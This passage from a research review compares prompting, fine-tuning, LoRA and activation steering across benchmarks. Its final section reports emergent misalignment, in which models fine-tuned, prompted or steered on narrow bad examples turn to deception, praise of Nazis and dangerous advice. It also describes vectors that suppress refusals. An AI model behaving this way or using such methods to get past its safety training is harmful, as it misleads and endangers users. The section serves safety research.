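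They also tried having the model make the inference when asked the question, using reinforcement learning to train it to write out a chain of reasoning that recalls relevant facts. This puts the facts in its context, where it can combine them. On syllogisms, this worked about as well as having the dataset in the prompt, and the benefit carried over to the second hierarchy.

It helped less with strict reversals, where no other chain of facts leads to the answer. The model then has to think of a candidate, recall what it knows about that candidate, and check whether it fits. The model scored well above chance this way but far below its score with the material in the prompt, because it was unreliable at checking its own recall.

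A more direct remedy is to retrieve the original document and put it back in the prompt. When Lampinen and colleagues gave their small transformers a relevant document along with irrelevant ones, the models answered the missing reversals very well. But this required training texts that contained a fact alongside its reversal. Without any, accuracy with retrieval was only about 12%. The flexibility of in-context learning therefore comes partly from training, and not every transformer has it.

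### Learning a made-up grammar

Fine-tuning worked better when the material was patterns instead of facts. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights to recognise strings from artificial languages. In one language, the symbol A10 becomes either "3 1" or "1 2 3", each half the time. Other symbols become other groups of digits, and higher-level rules combine the groups in certain orders.

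The researchers gave the models up to 1,024 strings and no instructions. They either fine-tuned the models on the strings for up to 50 epochs or listed the strings one after another in the prompt, repeating the list in some runs. They compared the results from the best epoch with those from the best number of repetitions.

They tested whether the prompted and trained versions each gave valid strings a higher probability than invalid ones that differed by a single edit. The score, called AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen valid string gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen invalid one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. They did not directly compare the probabilities that the two versions gave to valid strings, because a prompt and a weight change can shift all of a model's probabilities in different ways.

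| Model family | Fine-tuning, average over 1 to 1,024 strings | Prompt, up to 32 strings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Qwen | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Mistral | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| OPT | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Gemma | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Pythia | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3 | 0.88 | 0.59 |

The two columns cover different numbers of strings, so the gap between them doesn't measure the advantage of fine-tuning. When the number of strings was the same, fine-tuning did better than learning from the prompt in most models, and its advantage grew with the number of strings. In Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, learning from the prompt worked nearly as well.

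Performance also varied far more between models with in-context learning than with fine-tuning, and neither model size nor release date predicted in-context performance well. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model did better than its 12-billion-parameter one, and Llama-2-7B did better than Llama-3.1-8B. But part of the contrast with fine-tuning comes from averaging over training set sizes. All the fine-tuned models scored above 0.99 when the training sets were large enough, and including those scores in the averages makes the model families look more alike.

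Ghosh and colleagues also kept the grammar but replaced the digits with letters, or with tokens that rarely occur in pretraining. This affected the prompted model more than the fine-tuned one, and prompting did worst with the rare tokens. Rare tokens may cause trouble for the same reason nonsense names did in Gemini, which is that the model has poor representations of them and a prompt can't change its weights to improve them.

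To test generalisation, the researchers changed between one and five of the grammar's rules. The first change turned "1 2 3" into "1 3 2". The models learned the original language and then had to tell valid from invalid strings in the altered versions. In-context learning and fine-tuning scored about the same, and both did well only on the language with one change.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the two routes generalise equally well outside the taught language. This kind of generalisation differs from reversing a fact. The director's name follows from the sentence about the film, whereas nothing in the original strings implies that "1 3 2" will become valid, so even a perfect learner of the first grammar would have no reason to accept it. Equal scores on the altered grammars are therefore consistent with the prompt's advantage on reversals.

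### Learning curves over successive examples

*Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) follows learning by both routes as the number of examples grows, which final scores don't show. Each input was a pair of whole numbers below 100, treated as a point on a grid. A straight line separated the points labelled "Baz" from those labelled "Rud". Llama 3 8B received the same examples in the same order in the prompt and in training. For each number of examples, the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model, then tested all 10,000 points.

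Accuracy rose at a similar speed and reached a similar level with both methods, but the fine-tuned model was more confident. With few examples in its prompt, the model tended to give new points the same label as examples that shared one of their numbers, which produced stripes along rows and columns of the grid. It was also biased towards the diagonal, as if the task were to say which number was larger, so its answers fitted a steeper line when the true line was at 30 degrees and a shallower one when it was at 60. The fine-tuned model also did better on horizontal, vertical and diagonal lines than on others, but was less biased towards the diagonal.

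These habits probably come from pretraining, where comparing numbers is more common than dividing a grid at 30 degrees. They explain how a prompt can be an advantage on one task and a disadvantage on another. Similar stripes and diagonals appeared in Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, some of which learned the task less well than Llama did.

In one test, Confavreux and colleagues strictly alternated the labels, so that every Baz was followed by a Rud. The prompted model then labelled every new point Baz, including points that had appeared in the prompt as Rud. It continued the sequence of labels regardless of the numbers. Patterns that took longer to repeat had little or no effect.

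The model's activations looked alike in the early layers whether it learned from the prompt or by training, but diverged in later layers. After fine-tuning, the activations at the last token formed two groups pointing in opposite directions, one for each label. LoRA produced a weaker version of this pattern. With examples in the prompt, the activations continued to vary with the input through all the layers.

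One proposed explanation for why fine-tuning sometimes generalises worse is that it discards features the task doesn't need. On this task, however, fine-tuning and learning from the prompt generalised about equally well. The evidence for the explanation is also correlational. A causal test would be to prevent the activations from collapsing during fine-tuning and check whether generalisation improves.

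### Why the results differ

*When Thoughts Become Memory* provides a way to sort the possible reasons. In this paper, Chlon and Huang (2026) measure how much some material helps by the number of bits it saves, which is the base-2 logarithm of how many times more probable the right answer becomes. They prove that, on average,

gain = information stored + prior repair − decoding loss

The information stored is what the prompt or the changed weights contain about the answer. Prior repair is the benefit of learning what answers generally look like, such as their format, which even an irrelevant text can provide. Decoding loss is how far the model's prediction falls short of the best prediction possible from the stored information.

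Suppose the director is one of 32 people, and the model initially assigns each a probability of 1/32. A text that names the director provides 5 bits. If the model assigns the right name a probability of 1/2 with the text in its prompt, the gain is 4 bits and the decoding loss is 1 bit. If a fine-tuned model still assigns the name a probability of 1/32, the gain is zero. That model can produce the title from the name, so its weights contain the fact and all 5 bits are decoding loss. The equation holds for any model, so it doesn't explain why the loss occurs, but it distinguishes failing to store a fact from failing to use it.

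Fine-tuning is much better suited to a test on the taught grammar than to a test of reversals, because the grammar test requires more of the same predictions that training rewarded. In a reversal test, the model has to state a fact in a form that training never required.

The Google DeepMind researchers also taught Gemini an invented procedure that resembles taking derivatives, in which "35 to the power x" becomes "x to the power 35". With few examples, prompting worked better than fine-tuning. As they added more, prompting performed about the same while fine-tuning improved steadily. Two studies of the same task could therefore get opposite results if one used four examples and the other a thousand.

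The grammar strings are about 50 tokens long, so only around 40 fit into OPT's context window of 2,000 tokens, which limits what the prompt can store. More than a thousand fit into Qwen2.5-7B's window of 128,000, yet its performance stopped improving well before the window was full. All the strings were still available to attention, so Qwen must be limited mostly by how well it decodes what the prompt stores.

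**Model size.** Small models tend to make poorer use of a prompt. A smaller Gemini model, with 8 billion weights, did worse with the prompt than with plain fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) argued that earlier comparisons were unfair because they used models of different sizes. With the same models and the same number of examples, they found that both methods generalised similarly, with large variation. When they gave the models 16 examples of a task about whether one sentence implies another, fine-tuning did better at most sizes. A prompted OPT model needed 30 billion weights to match a fine-tuned one with 6.7 billion.

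Fine-tuning has many settings, and a poor choice makes prompting look better by comparison. Ghosh and colleagues criticise earlier studies that fine-tuned for only one epoch, or for two to five. Their own comparison used a fixed learning rate for each model family and no LoRA, so it may still understate how well fine-tuning works. How the text is divided also matters. Splitting documents into single sentences improved Gemini's results when the data included added inferences, perhaps because a model learns little from a sentence it can easily predict from the preceding text. Without the added inferences, splitting sometimes made the results worse.

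### What matched data cannot show about mechanism

The reversal gap is evidence against the idea that a prompt has the same effect as ordinary next-token training on the same text. It does not rule out that a prompt acts like another kind of weight update. The implicit updates described by Dherin and colleagues differ from question to question, while fine-tuning produces one weight change that is used for every question. A method that computed a new weight change for each question, with the text still available, might reverse facts as well as a prompt does.

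Similar scores don't show that the mechanisms match either. Ghosh and colleagues compared the losses that the two versions of each model gave to the same strings. The correlations were positive but below 0.8, and they tended to fall as the models learned more of the language. This suggests that the two routes produce high losses on different strings. But the comparison covers only outputs, and two different mechanisms could produce high losses on the same strings simply because those strings are long or contain rare combinations.

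After training with blanked copies, Coda-Forno and colleagues' models could answer in both directions as if they had stored each fact once, but they had apparently stored it as two separate entries. A model's activations for a fact and for its reverse were far apart, and a linear classifier could not distinguish the step from a fact to its reverse from the step to an unrelated fact. A nonlinear link between the two entries remains possible. Testing whether a prompted model also uses separate entries would require changing the fact in one direction inside the model and checking whether the answer in the other direction changes too.

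## Head-to-head trials of prompts, steering and LoRA

To compare ways of controlling a model, researchers need to give each method the same target and score it the same way. In a control benchmark, they choose a concept, such as the sea, and give the model unrelated requests, such as how to renew a passport. A method succeeds if the answer mentions the sea, still addresses the passport question, and reads well.

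Another language model, the judge, usually marks each answer from 0 to 2 for expression of the concept (C), relevance to the request (I) and fluency (F). The total is the harmonic mean of the three marks:

total = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any mark is zero, the total is zero. Suppose that with moderate steering the answer explains how to renew a passport and mentions a harbour once. It gets 1 for expressing the sea and 2 for each of the other marks, so the total is 3/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. With stronger steering, the answer is mostly about waves, repeats itself and mentions passports only in passing. The mark for expression rises to 2 but the other two fall to 1, so the total drops to 3/(0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2. If even stronger steering removes passports altogether, the total is zero.

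The relevance mark measures only whether an answer is on topic, so an answer with wrong advice about passports can still get full marks. The judge is also imprecise. In a check of one widely used judge, five people each scored 30 answers. The correlation was 0.58 between the judge and the people, and 0.57 among the people. The judge is therefore about as reliable as another person, but people agree only moderately. Averaging over thousands of answers removes most of the random error, but not any consistent bias in the judge toward one method's style of answer.

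### Broad targets and exact wordings

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) was the first large benchmark of this kind, with 500 concepts and two Gemma 2 models, of 2 and 9 billion weights. Prompting outperformed every other method, and fine-tuning came second. Steering with sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines. A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has a direction that can serve as a steering vector.

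Later work has changed part of this ranking. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to select and label the features of sparse autoencoders, which brought the autoencoders close to LoRA's score. Their earlier poor results evidently came partly from the choice of features. Heyman and Vandeputte report that their modules, which vary the steering strength from token to token, compare favourably with prompting on the same benchmark.

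*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark that orders its concepts from general to specific. The concepts in AxBench, which come from descriptions of autoencoder features, have no such order. SteerEval has 72 concepts in three areas (personality, sentiment and features of language), each with three levels. For personality, a broad target is to express autonomy, a narrower one is to express it through self-directed choice, and the most specific is to use the word "self-authored". A judge marks answers from 0 to 4.

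The table gives the harmonic mean, averaged over the three areas and three models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

| Method | Broad target | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| Extracted vector | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| Trained vector | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

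Both kinds of vector did about as well as a prompt without examples on broad targets. When the target was an exact wording, the extracted vector had almost no effect, and the trained vector scored less than half as high as the prompts.

This is probably partly because the prompt contains the required word, so the model only has to copy it at a suitable point. A constant vector acts with the same strength at every token, though the word belongs at only one or two. But the constant vectors that Gröger and colleagues trained for every layer did well at exact transformations, so constant vectors don't necessarily fail at such tasks.

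### SteerScope and its measure of side effects

AxBench and SteerEval count only losses of relevance and fluency as side effects. A steered model could also become worse at mathematics or easier to talk into harmful answers, and its total would not change. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* introduced SteerScope to measure such effects. It compares 23 methods on 500 concepts, again in the 2- and 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 models, with 15 metrics. One metric is expression of the concept, one is how well the effect carries over to other languages, and two concern training data. The other eleven are side effects:

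- relevance and fluency
- knowledge, language understanding, mathematics and following precise instructions
- truthfulness and two measures of social bias
- how often the model answers harmful requests, and how often it refuses harmless ones

For each side effect, the researchers divide the loss relative to the unsteered model by the length of its scale, then average the eleven results into a composite. A composite of 0.10 means an average loss of a tenth of the scale. A severe loss on one metric can have little effect on the composite. If relevance fell by 0.44 on its two-point scale and nothing else changed, the composite would be only 0.22/11 = 0.02.

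The main prompting baseline is an instruction that a larger language model writes for each concept, sometimes with examples. Any steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than this prompt also had a larger composite side effect. Heyman and Vandeputte's method with a module in every layer came closest to the prompt on AxBench's total. At its best strength, it raised expression by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger one, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

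The next table breaks down the AxBench total for the larger model on English requests. Values are changes from the unadapted model, and the last column gives the change in the total for the smaller model.

| Method | Expression gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Total gained | Total gained, smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| One-sentence prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
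| Token-dependent steering, every layer | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 | 0.95 |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Extracted vector | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Token-dependent steering beats the main prompt on the AxBench total in both models. But in the larger model it loses five times as much relevance as the main prompt, so the better choice depends on how much a user cares about the original request. The one-sentence prompt, which tells the model to include the concept even where it makes no sense, has the same problem. Prompting therefore doesn't automatically avoid the trade-off, and the main prompt did well partly because of its wording.

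LoRA scored below the main prompt in both models. In the larger model, its outputs expressed the concepts less and lost more relevance and fluency. In the smaller one, they expressed the concepts slightly more but lost nearly three times as much relevance. Full fine-tuning had a lower total score than LoRA. The results for LoRA and full fine-tuning are the least certain in the table, because each method used only one set of training settings per model, and the full fine-tuning row covers 15 concepts while the others cover 50.

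The researchers also tested whether the main result depended on weighting the eleven side effects equally. They drew a million random sets of weights and counted how often some other method had both stronger expression and smaller side effects than the main prompt. When all sets of weights were equally likely, this happened in less than 0.2% of draws. When they favoured sets that put most of the weight on a few metrics, it happened in 11% of draws for the smaller model and 8% for the larger. So someone who cares about only one or two kinds of side effect may do better with steering. The rankings differed between metrics, and a method's effect on false refusals predicted little about its other side effects.

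The result doesn't show that the prompt beats every steering method, either. Steering can produce stronger expression than the prompt, but with larger side effects, so it is neither better nor worse overall. Most steering methods also allow continuous changes in strength, whereas a prompt has to be rewritten.

If anything, tuning favoured steering. The researchers tried up to 14 strengths for most steering methods and picked the best one on the same English requests they used for scoring. The prompts and LoRA had only one setting. The choice of layer, however, may have put steering at a disadvantage. Every method that acts on one layer used layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model and 48% of the way through the larger.

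Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, searched for the best layer for seven behaviours in four other models. The best layers were 35 to 52% of the way through three of the models and 63 to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5. Layer 20 may therefore be too late in the smaller Gemma. Heyman and Vandeputte's single-layer method raised the total by only 0.32 in that model, compared with 0.93 in the larger one, while results for the version that acts on every layer differed much less between the two. The two models also differ in size, so this comparison can't establish whether the choice of layer explains the smaller gain.

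### Requests in other languages

SteerScope trained and tuned each method in English, then tested the models with requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. In the larger model, as in the earlier example from the smaller one, the concepts usually still appeared, but the answers were less relevant to the requests than in English. LoRA's gain in expression rose from 0.82 to 0.99, while its loss of relevance rose from 0.19 to 0.51.

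The next figures show how much of each method's gain in the total remained.

| Method | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Main prompt | 100% | 95% |
| LoRA | 92% | 94% |
| Token-dependent steering, every layer | 92% | 96% |
| Full fine-tuning | 68% | 83% |
| Extracted vector | 46% | 88% |

The prompt's advantage over LoRA and token-dependent steering is small in the smaller model and disappears in the larger one. These percentages can mislead without the original gains. One method kept 123% of its original gain in the larger model, but that gain rose only from 0.21 to 0.26, still a quarter of the prompt's.

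LoRA worked far better on new languages in SteerScope than on new wordings in Skianis and Likas's tests. The training data probably explain much of the difference, because Skianis and Likas used sixteen examples in one fixed format, while SteerScope used answers to many ordinary requests.

### How many examples each method needs

SteerScope's training data contained 144 answers for each concept, in 72 pairs of one answer with the concept and one without. The researchers also tried smaller sets of 6, 12, 36 and 72 answers. Extracted vectors kept much of their effect with only a few answers, but LoRA and token-dependent steering needed more to approach their full effect.

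Keeping most of an effect is not much use if the effect is small, though. In a separate test with 24 answers per concept, the larger model's total rose by 0.21 with extracted vectors, 0.91 with token-dependent steering and only 0.09 with LoRA. LoRA raised the smaller model's total by 0.39. The main prompt, which needs no training answers, raised the larger model's total by 1.06. Token-dependent steering partly relies on prompting here, because its training starts from the same written instruction.

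Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, looked for a method that works with very few example answers. They keep the direction d of the steering vector fixed and let the strength depend on the activation h:

h′ = h + (c·h + c₀)d

A linear classifier or a similar model finds the direction d from prompts, usually 200, labelled by whether they contain the concept. Gradient descent on ten example answers then finds c and c₀ for every layer. If c·h + c₀ is 3 at one token and −1 at the next, the method steers the model towards the concept at the first token and away from it at the second. Heyman and Vandeputte train the direction as well, and their modules never steer against it.

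The eleven tasks included translation, step-by-step mathematics, positive film reviews and C++ programming. Only the prompted model received an instruction to do the task. The table gives average accuracy on ten of the tasks, excluding one that involved answering harmful requests.

| Model | Constant steering | LoRA | Context-dependent steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.5% | 62.4% | 58.3% |
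| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% | 78.8% | 86.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.6% | 82.9% | 83.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.1% | 77.9% | 88.4% |

In Qwen, instructions in the prompt gave 86.8% on the same tasks, about the same as context-dependent steering.

The comparison with LoRA used the same ten answers for both methods, but steering also had the labelled prompts. The two methods therefore did not learn from equal data, though needing labels rather than more answers is a practical advantage of steering, because labels are much easier to collect. With 100 answers, LoRA caught up, scoring higher than steering in the two smaller Llama models and slightly lower in the other two. With 450, steering was ahead again in all four, by one to four points. These later figures include the harmful-request task, on which LoRA had almost completely failed with ten answers.

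Varying the steering strength with context helped much more on mathematics and translation than on simple changes of style. Compared with constant steering, it raised the score from 42% to 76% on mathematics and from 43% to 65% on translation, but only from 86% to 88% on positive reviews. A task with many different steps seems to need different amounts of steering along the way.

Qwen averaged 72% on all eleven tasks with a random direction in each layer and a context-dependent strength, compared with 87% for directions from labelled prompts. Random directions with constant strength gave 32%. Training a strength that varies with context can thus make an arbitrary direction useful, so good control by this method is poor evidence that the direction represents the concept.

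### Strength and the kind of behaviour

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. As steering strength increased, the behaviour usually became more pronounced, peaked at a low or moderate strength, and then weakened. Relevance and coherence fell throughout. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found a similar peak in the probability of words related to a steered concept.

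Steering's success depended heavily on the kind of behaviour. A judge scored the behaviours from 0 to 100.

| Behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's dispositions but can't supply knowledge. However, Llama evidently contains enough information about Marie Curie to imitate her, since it imitated her well when prompted, so the vector must have failed to elicit that information. Steering also fell behind prompting, by 22 points, at imitating a pirate, which takes little specialised knowledge. One possible reason for both results is that the vector acted only on layer 15, while attention heads in every layer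 can access a name in the prompt.

Relevance averaged 44 with steering and about 80 with prompting. The steering average covers all trials, so it probably includes strengths well past the peak and overstates how much steering at a well-chosen strength reduces relevance.

Bas and Novak also tested whether one can predict which vectors will work. The gap between the activations for positive and negative examples was almost uncorrelated with success across the 50 behaviours (a correlation of −0.045). Using more examples helped because the model could then take stronger steering before its answers degraded.

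### Steering within a limit on lost ability

One can also decide how much loss of ability is acceptable and steer as strongly as that allows, instead of choosing the strength with the best total. Raj did this with Panickssery and colleagues' extracted vectors in four models of 7 to 8 billion weights. Raj steered each model towards and away from seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, for a total of 56 cases.

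For each case, Raj picked the strength with the largest effect on behaviour for which three benchmarks of knowledge and common sense all met this condition:

lower end of the 95% interval for the change in accuracy ≥ −ε

The limit ε on accuracy loss was 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. If accuracy falls by 0.8 points and the interval runs from −2.1 to 0.5, the strength fails at a limit of 1 but passes at 3, because the loss could be as large as 2.1 points. Raj then fixed the strength and tested it on new questions.

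| Limit | Cases with any usable strength | Cases that passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 |

At the strictest limit, the effect on behaviour held up in 23 of the 24 cases, so nearly all the failures came from the ability tests. Some of these failures may be due to noise, as Raj acknowledges, because a test with about 1,500 questions can't measure a one-point change precisely.

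Other abilities declined even when the losses on three benchmarks stayed within the limit. At the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K mathematics problems fell by 10 points on average, and perplexity on ordinary text rose by 6.6%. The GSM8K figure is rough because it comes from 64 questions. The fall was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases.

Raj chose the vectors and strengths using questions with two possible answers, and the effects did not always carry over to free-form writing. On a scale from 0 to 4, sycophancy was 2.29 without steering, 1.35 with negative steering and 2.77 with positive steering, but hallucination rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 with steering in either direction.

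Side effects also depend on the target behaviour. When Hsu and colleagues adapted models to solve mathematics problems, average accuracy over all eleven tasks changed by a few points with either LoRA or context-dependent steering. When they trained the models to answer harmful requests, LoRA lowered the average by 45 to 67 points without producing the intended behaviour, while context-dependent steering lowered it by 1 to 19 points.

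### Targets that suit a prompt

Most of these benchmarks give prompting one advantage, because the prompt contains the same short description of the target that the judge uses to mark the answer. A writer's style or an unstated preference may be easier to show in examples than to describe. Even on SteerEval's easily described targets, adding three examples usually improved the prompt.

A prompt also works only as far as the model follows it. Hsu and colleagues tested four models on refusing toxic requests. The models succeeded 44 to 68% of the time with instructions in the prompt, and 86 to 100% with context-dependent steering. The gap was wider when the task was to answer harmful requests, which safety training teaches the models to refuse. Prompts succeeded at most 13% of the time and steering 65 to 88%. Small models can fail to follow even harmless instructions. Llama 3.2 1B succeeded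 31% of the time when prompted to make reviews positive, and steering raised this to 77%.

This last problem should shrink in larger models. In Llama 3.1 70B, the same instruction worked every time, while context-dependent steering worked 83% of the time. Nearly all the other comparisons used models with at most 9 billion weights, so they may understate how well prompts control the much larger models that most people use. They are weaker evidence of how well steering or LoRA would work in those larger models, because the best layers, strengths and training settings already differ between small models.

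## Narrow examples with broad effects, by all three routes

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that follows from training on a narrow set of bad answers. This side effect is much larger than the losses of relevance and fluency that most control benchmarks measure. Researchers have since produced it with prompts and steering vectors too.

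The effect of training on insecure code depends partly on whether the user asked for it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets from the original experiments. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither dataset made the model misaligned on the standard test questions.

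The standard test has eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence, which excludes gibberish. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on three versions of each question. Before training, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on insecure code raised this to 4%, and fine-tuning on bad legal, medical or security advice raised it to 20 to 26%.

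*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from reinforcement learning that rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers. It also reports the effect after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, which is evidence against the idea that narrow fine-tuning merely makes a model forget its safety training.

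### Which prompts bring it out

The misalignment is broad but uneven. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran 822 test prompts through models before the models were fine-tuned, and measured how far each prompt's activation was from the average activation for the training prompts. The closer a test prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and used the layer that gave the strongest correlation, so distance would predict the answer to a single prompt less well.

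Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations before fine-tuning predict alignment afterwards. Fine-tuning shifted the activations for training and test prompts in partly the same directions. This fits Gröger and colleagues' finding that much of what a LoRA adds is the same for every input, since a constant change learned from bad medical advice would also affect how the model handles questions about money.

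A fine-tuned model can pass the usual test for misalignment and still be misaligned on prompts that look like its training data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% when the system prompt asked for the answer in the form of a Python string.

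### Narrow examples in the prompt

In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) put narrow examples of bad answers in the prompt and then asked harmless, unrelated questions. They tested Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen models. With 16 examples, between 1% and 24% of the answers were misaligned, depending on the model and the subject of the examples. The effect appeared with as few as two examples, while the fine-tuning experiments used thousands.

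Larger models were usually more susceptible, perhaps because they generally make better use of what is in their prompts. Having the model reason before it answered did not reliably prevent misalignment. Afonin and colleagues propose that the examples create a conflict between following the context and being safe. Misalignment fell when they told the models to put safety first and rose when they told them to put the context first. These results fit their explanation, but an instruction to be safe would probably reduce harmful answers whatever had caused them.

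### A vector trained on one example

Steering can have the same effect with even less data. In *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, Dunefsky used gradient descent to train a vector that made Qwen2.5-Coder-14B continue a single program with harmful code. Adding the vector while the model answered the eight standard questions made harmful answers much more likely. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model never used the word "suppress" without steering, but used it in 3 to 19 of 100 answers with steering, depending on which of four such vectors was added.

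The vectors for harmful code often made the model refuse to answer, so Dunefsky added a second vector that prevented refusals. By itself, this second vector caused far less misalignment overall than the two kinds of vector combined, but it accounted for some of the change. On a question about gender roles, for example, 26 of 100 answers used the word "nurturing" with the second vector alone, about as many as with two of the combinations.

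A single example would probably not be enough for fine-tuning, because Betley and colleagues found that varied training data were crucial. Dunefsky suggests that a vector differs from fine-tuning in this respect because it is small. Fine-tuning can change enough weights to memorise one example, but a vector has so little capacity that it is more likely to produce the example through some general tendency. Dunefsky also varied the strength of one vector on the question about ruling the world. The general tendency was clearest at low strengths, while at high strengths the model began to write code and talk about hacking.

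### Persona features in GPT-4o

The OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find out what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o. They ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning it on incorrect answers, and ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen. Then they steered the model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

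The strongest feature had the tenth-largest increase in activity. In ordinary text it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it produced misaligned answers, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it reduced them. The researchers limited the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) notes that steered answers were still sometimes incoherent or ended abruptly, and that fine-tuning can cause subtler changes.

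Their explanation is that the model learns many kinds of character from its pretraining text, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad answers about one subject strengthens a malicious character, because this makes those answers more probable and so lowers the loss. It also strengthens the character's other habits, which then show up in answers on other subjects.

The toxic persona feature is only part of the explanation. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm or satire. Models trained on obviously wrong advice had more activity in the sarcasm features and gave more absurd answers, while models trained on subtly wrong advice had more activity in a feature for understatement. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors. No single feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's full pattern of behaviour.

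The feature could still be useful as an early warning. Its activity rose noticeably when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the model gave no misaligned answers in the test at that level. Misaligned answers appeared only when 25% of the health data or 75% of the code was bad.

### Reversal with harmless examples

The OpenAI researchers then fine-tuned the misaligned GPT-4o on secure code. It had become misaligned after training on 6,000 insecure examples, but about 120 secure ones were enough to bring its misalignment score to roughly zero. Correct health advice, though unrelated to code, worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned after 35 training steps.

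The retraining did not completely undo the original training. On a wider set of tests, some harmful behaviours had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Retraining on health advice seems mainly to have stopped the bad behaviour from spreading to other subjects.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that misalignment disappeared after a few good examples, but it traced most of the speed to a difference in length between the good and bad answers. When the lengths were equal, the researchers could repeatedly make a model misaligned and then aligned again. A similar check on GPT-4o would show whether length contributed to its quick recovery. Dubiński and colleagues found that even after much more training on harmless data, a prompt that resembles the original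 data can bring back a little of the misalignment.

### Harmless facts about a person

Harmless examples in a prompt can also have broad effects. In a 2026 forum post, Berczi, Kim and colleagues describe giving Llama 3.3 70B short questions and answers about a person's birthplace, habits and taste in music. Each fact was harmless and true of many people, but together they fit Adolf Hitler, whom the prompt never named. With about six facts, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time, and with fifteen it nearly always did.

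Its answers to unrelated questions changed at the same time. On five of the standard questions, the average alignment score fell from about 92 to 53, according to the post's summary. Elsewhere in the post, the score is given as 20 to 30 with 32 facts. On a broader set of 38 questions, it fell only from 91 to 74. GPT-4.1 took on the identity about 90% of the time, but its alignment score stayed between 70 and 80.

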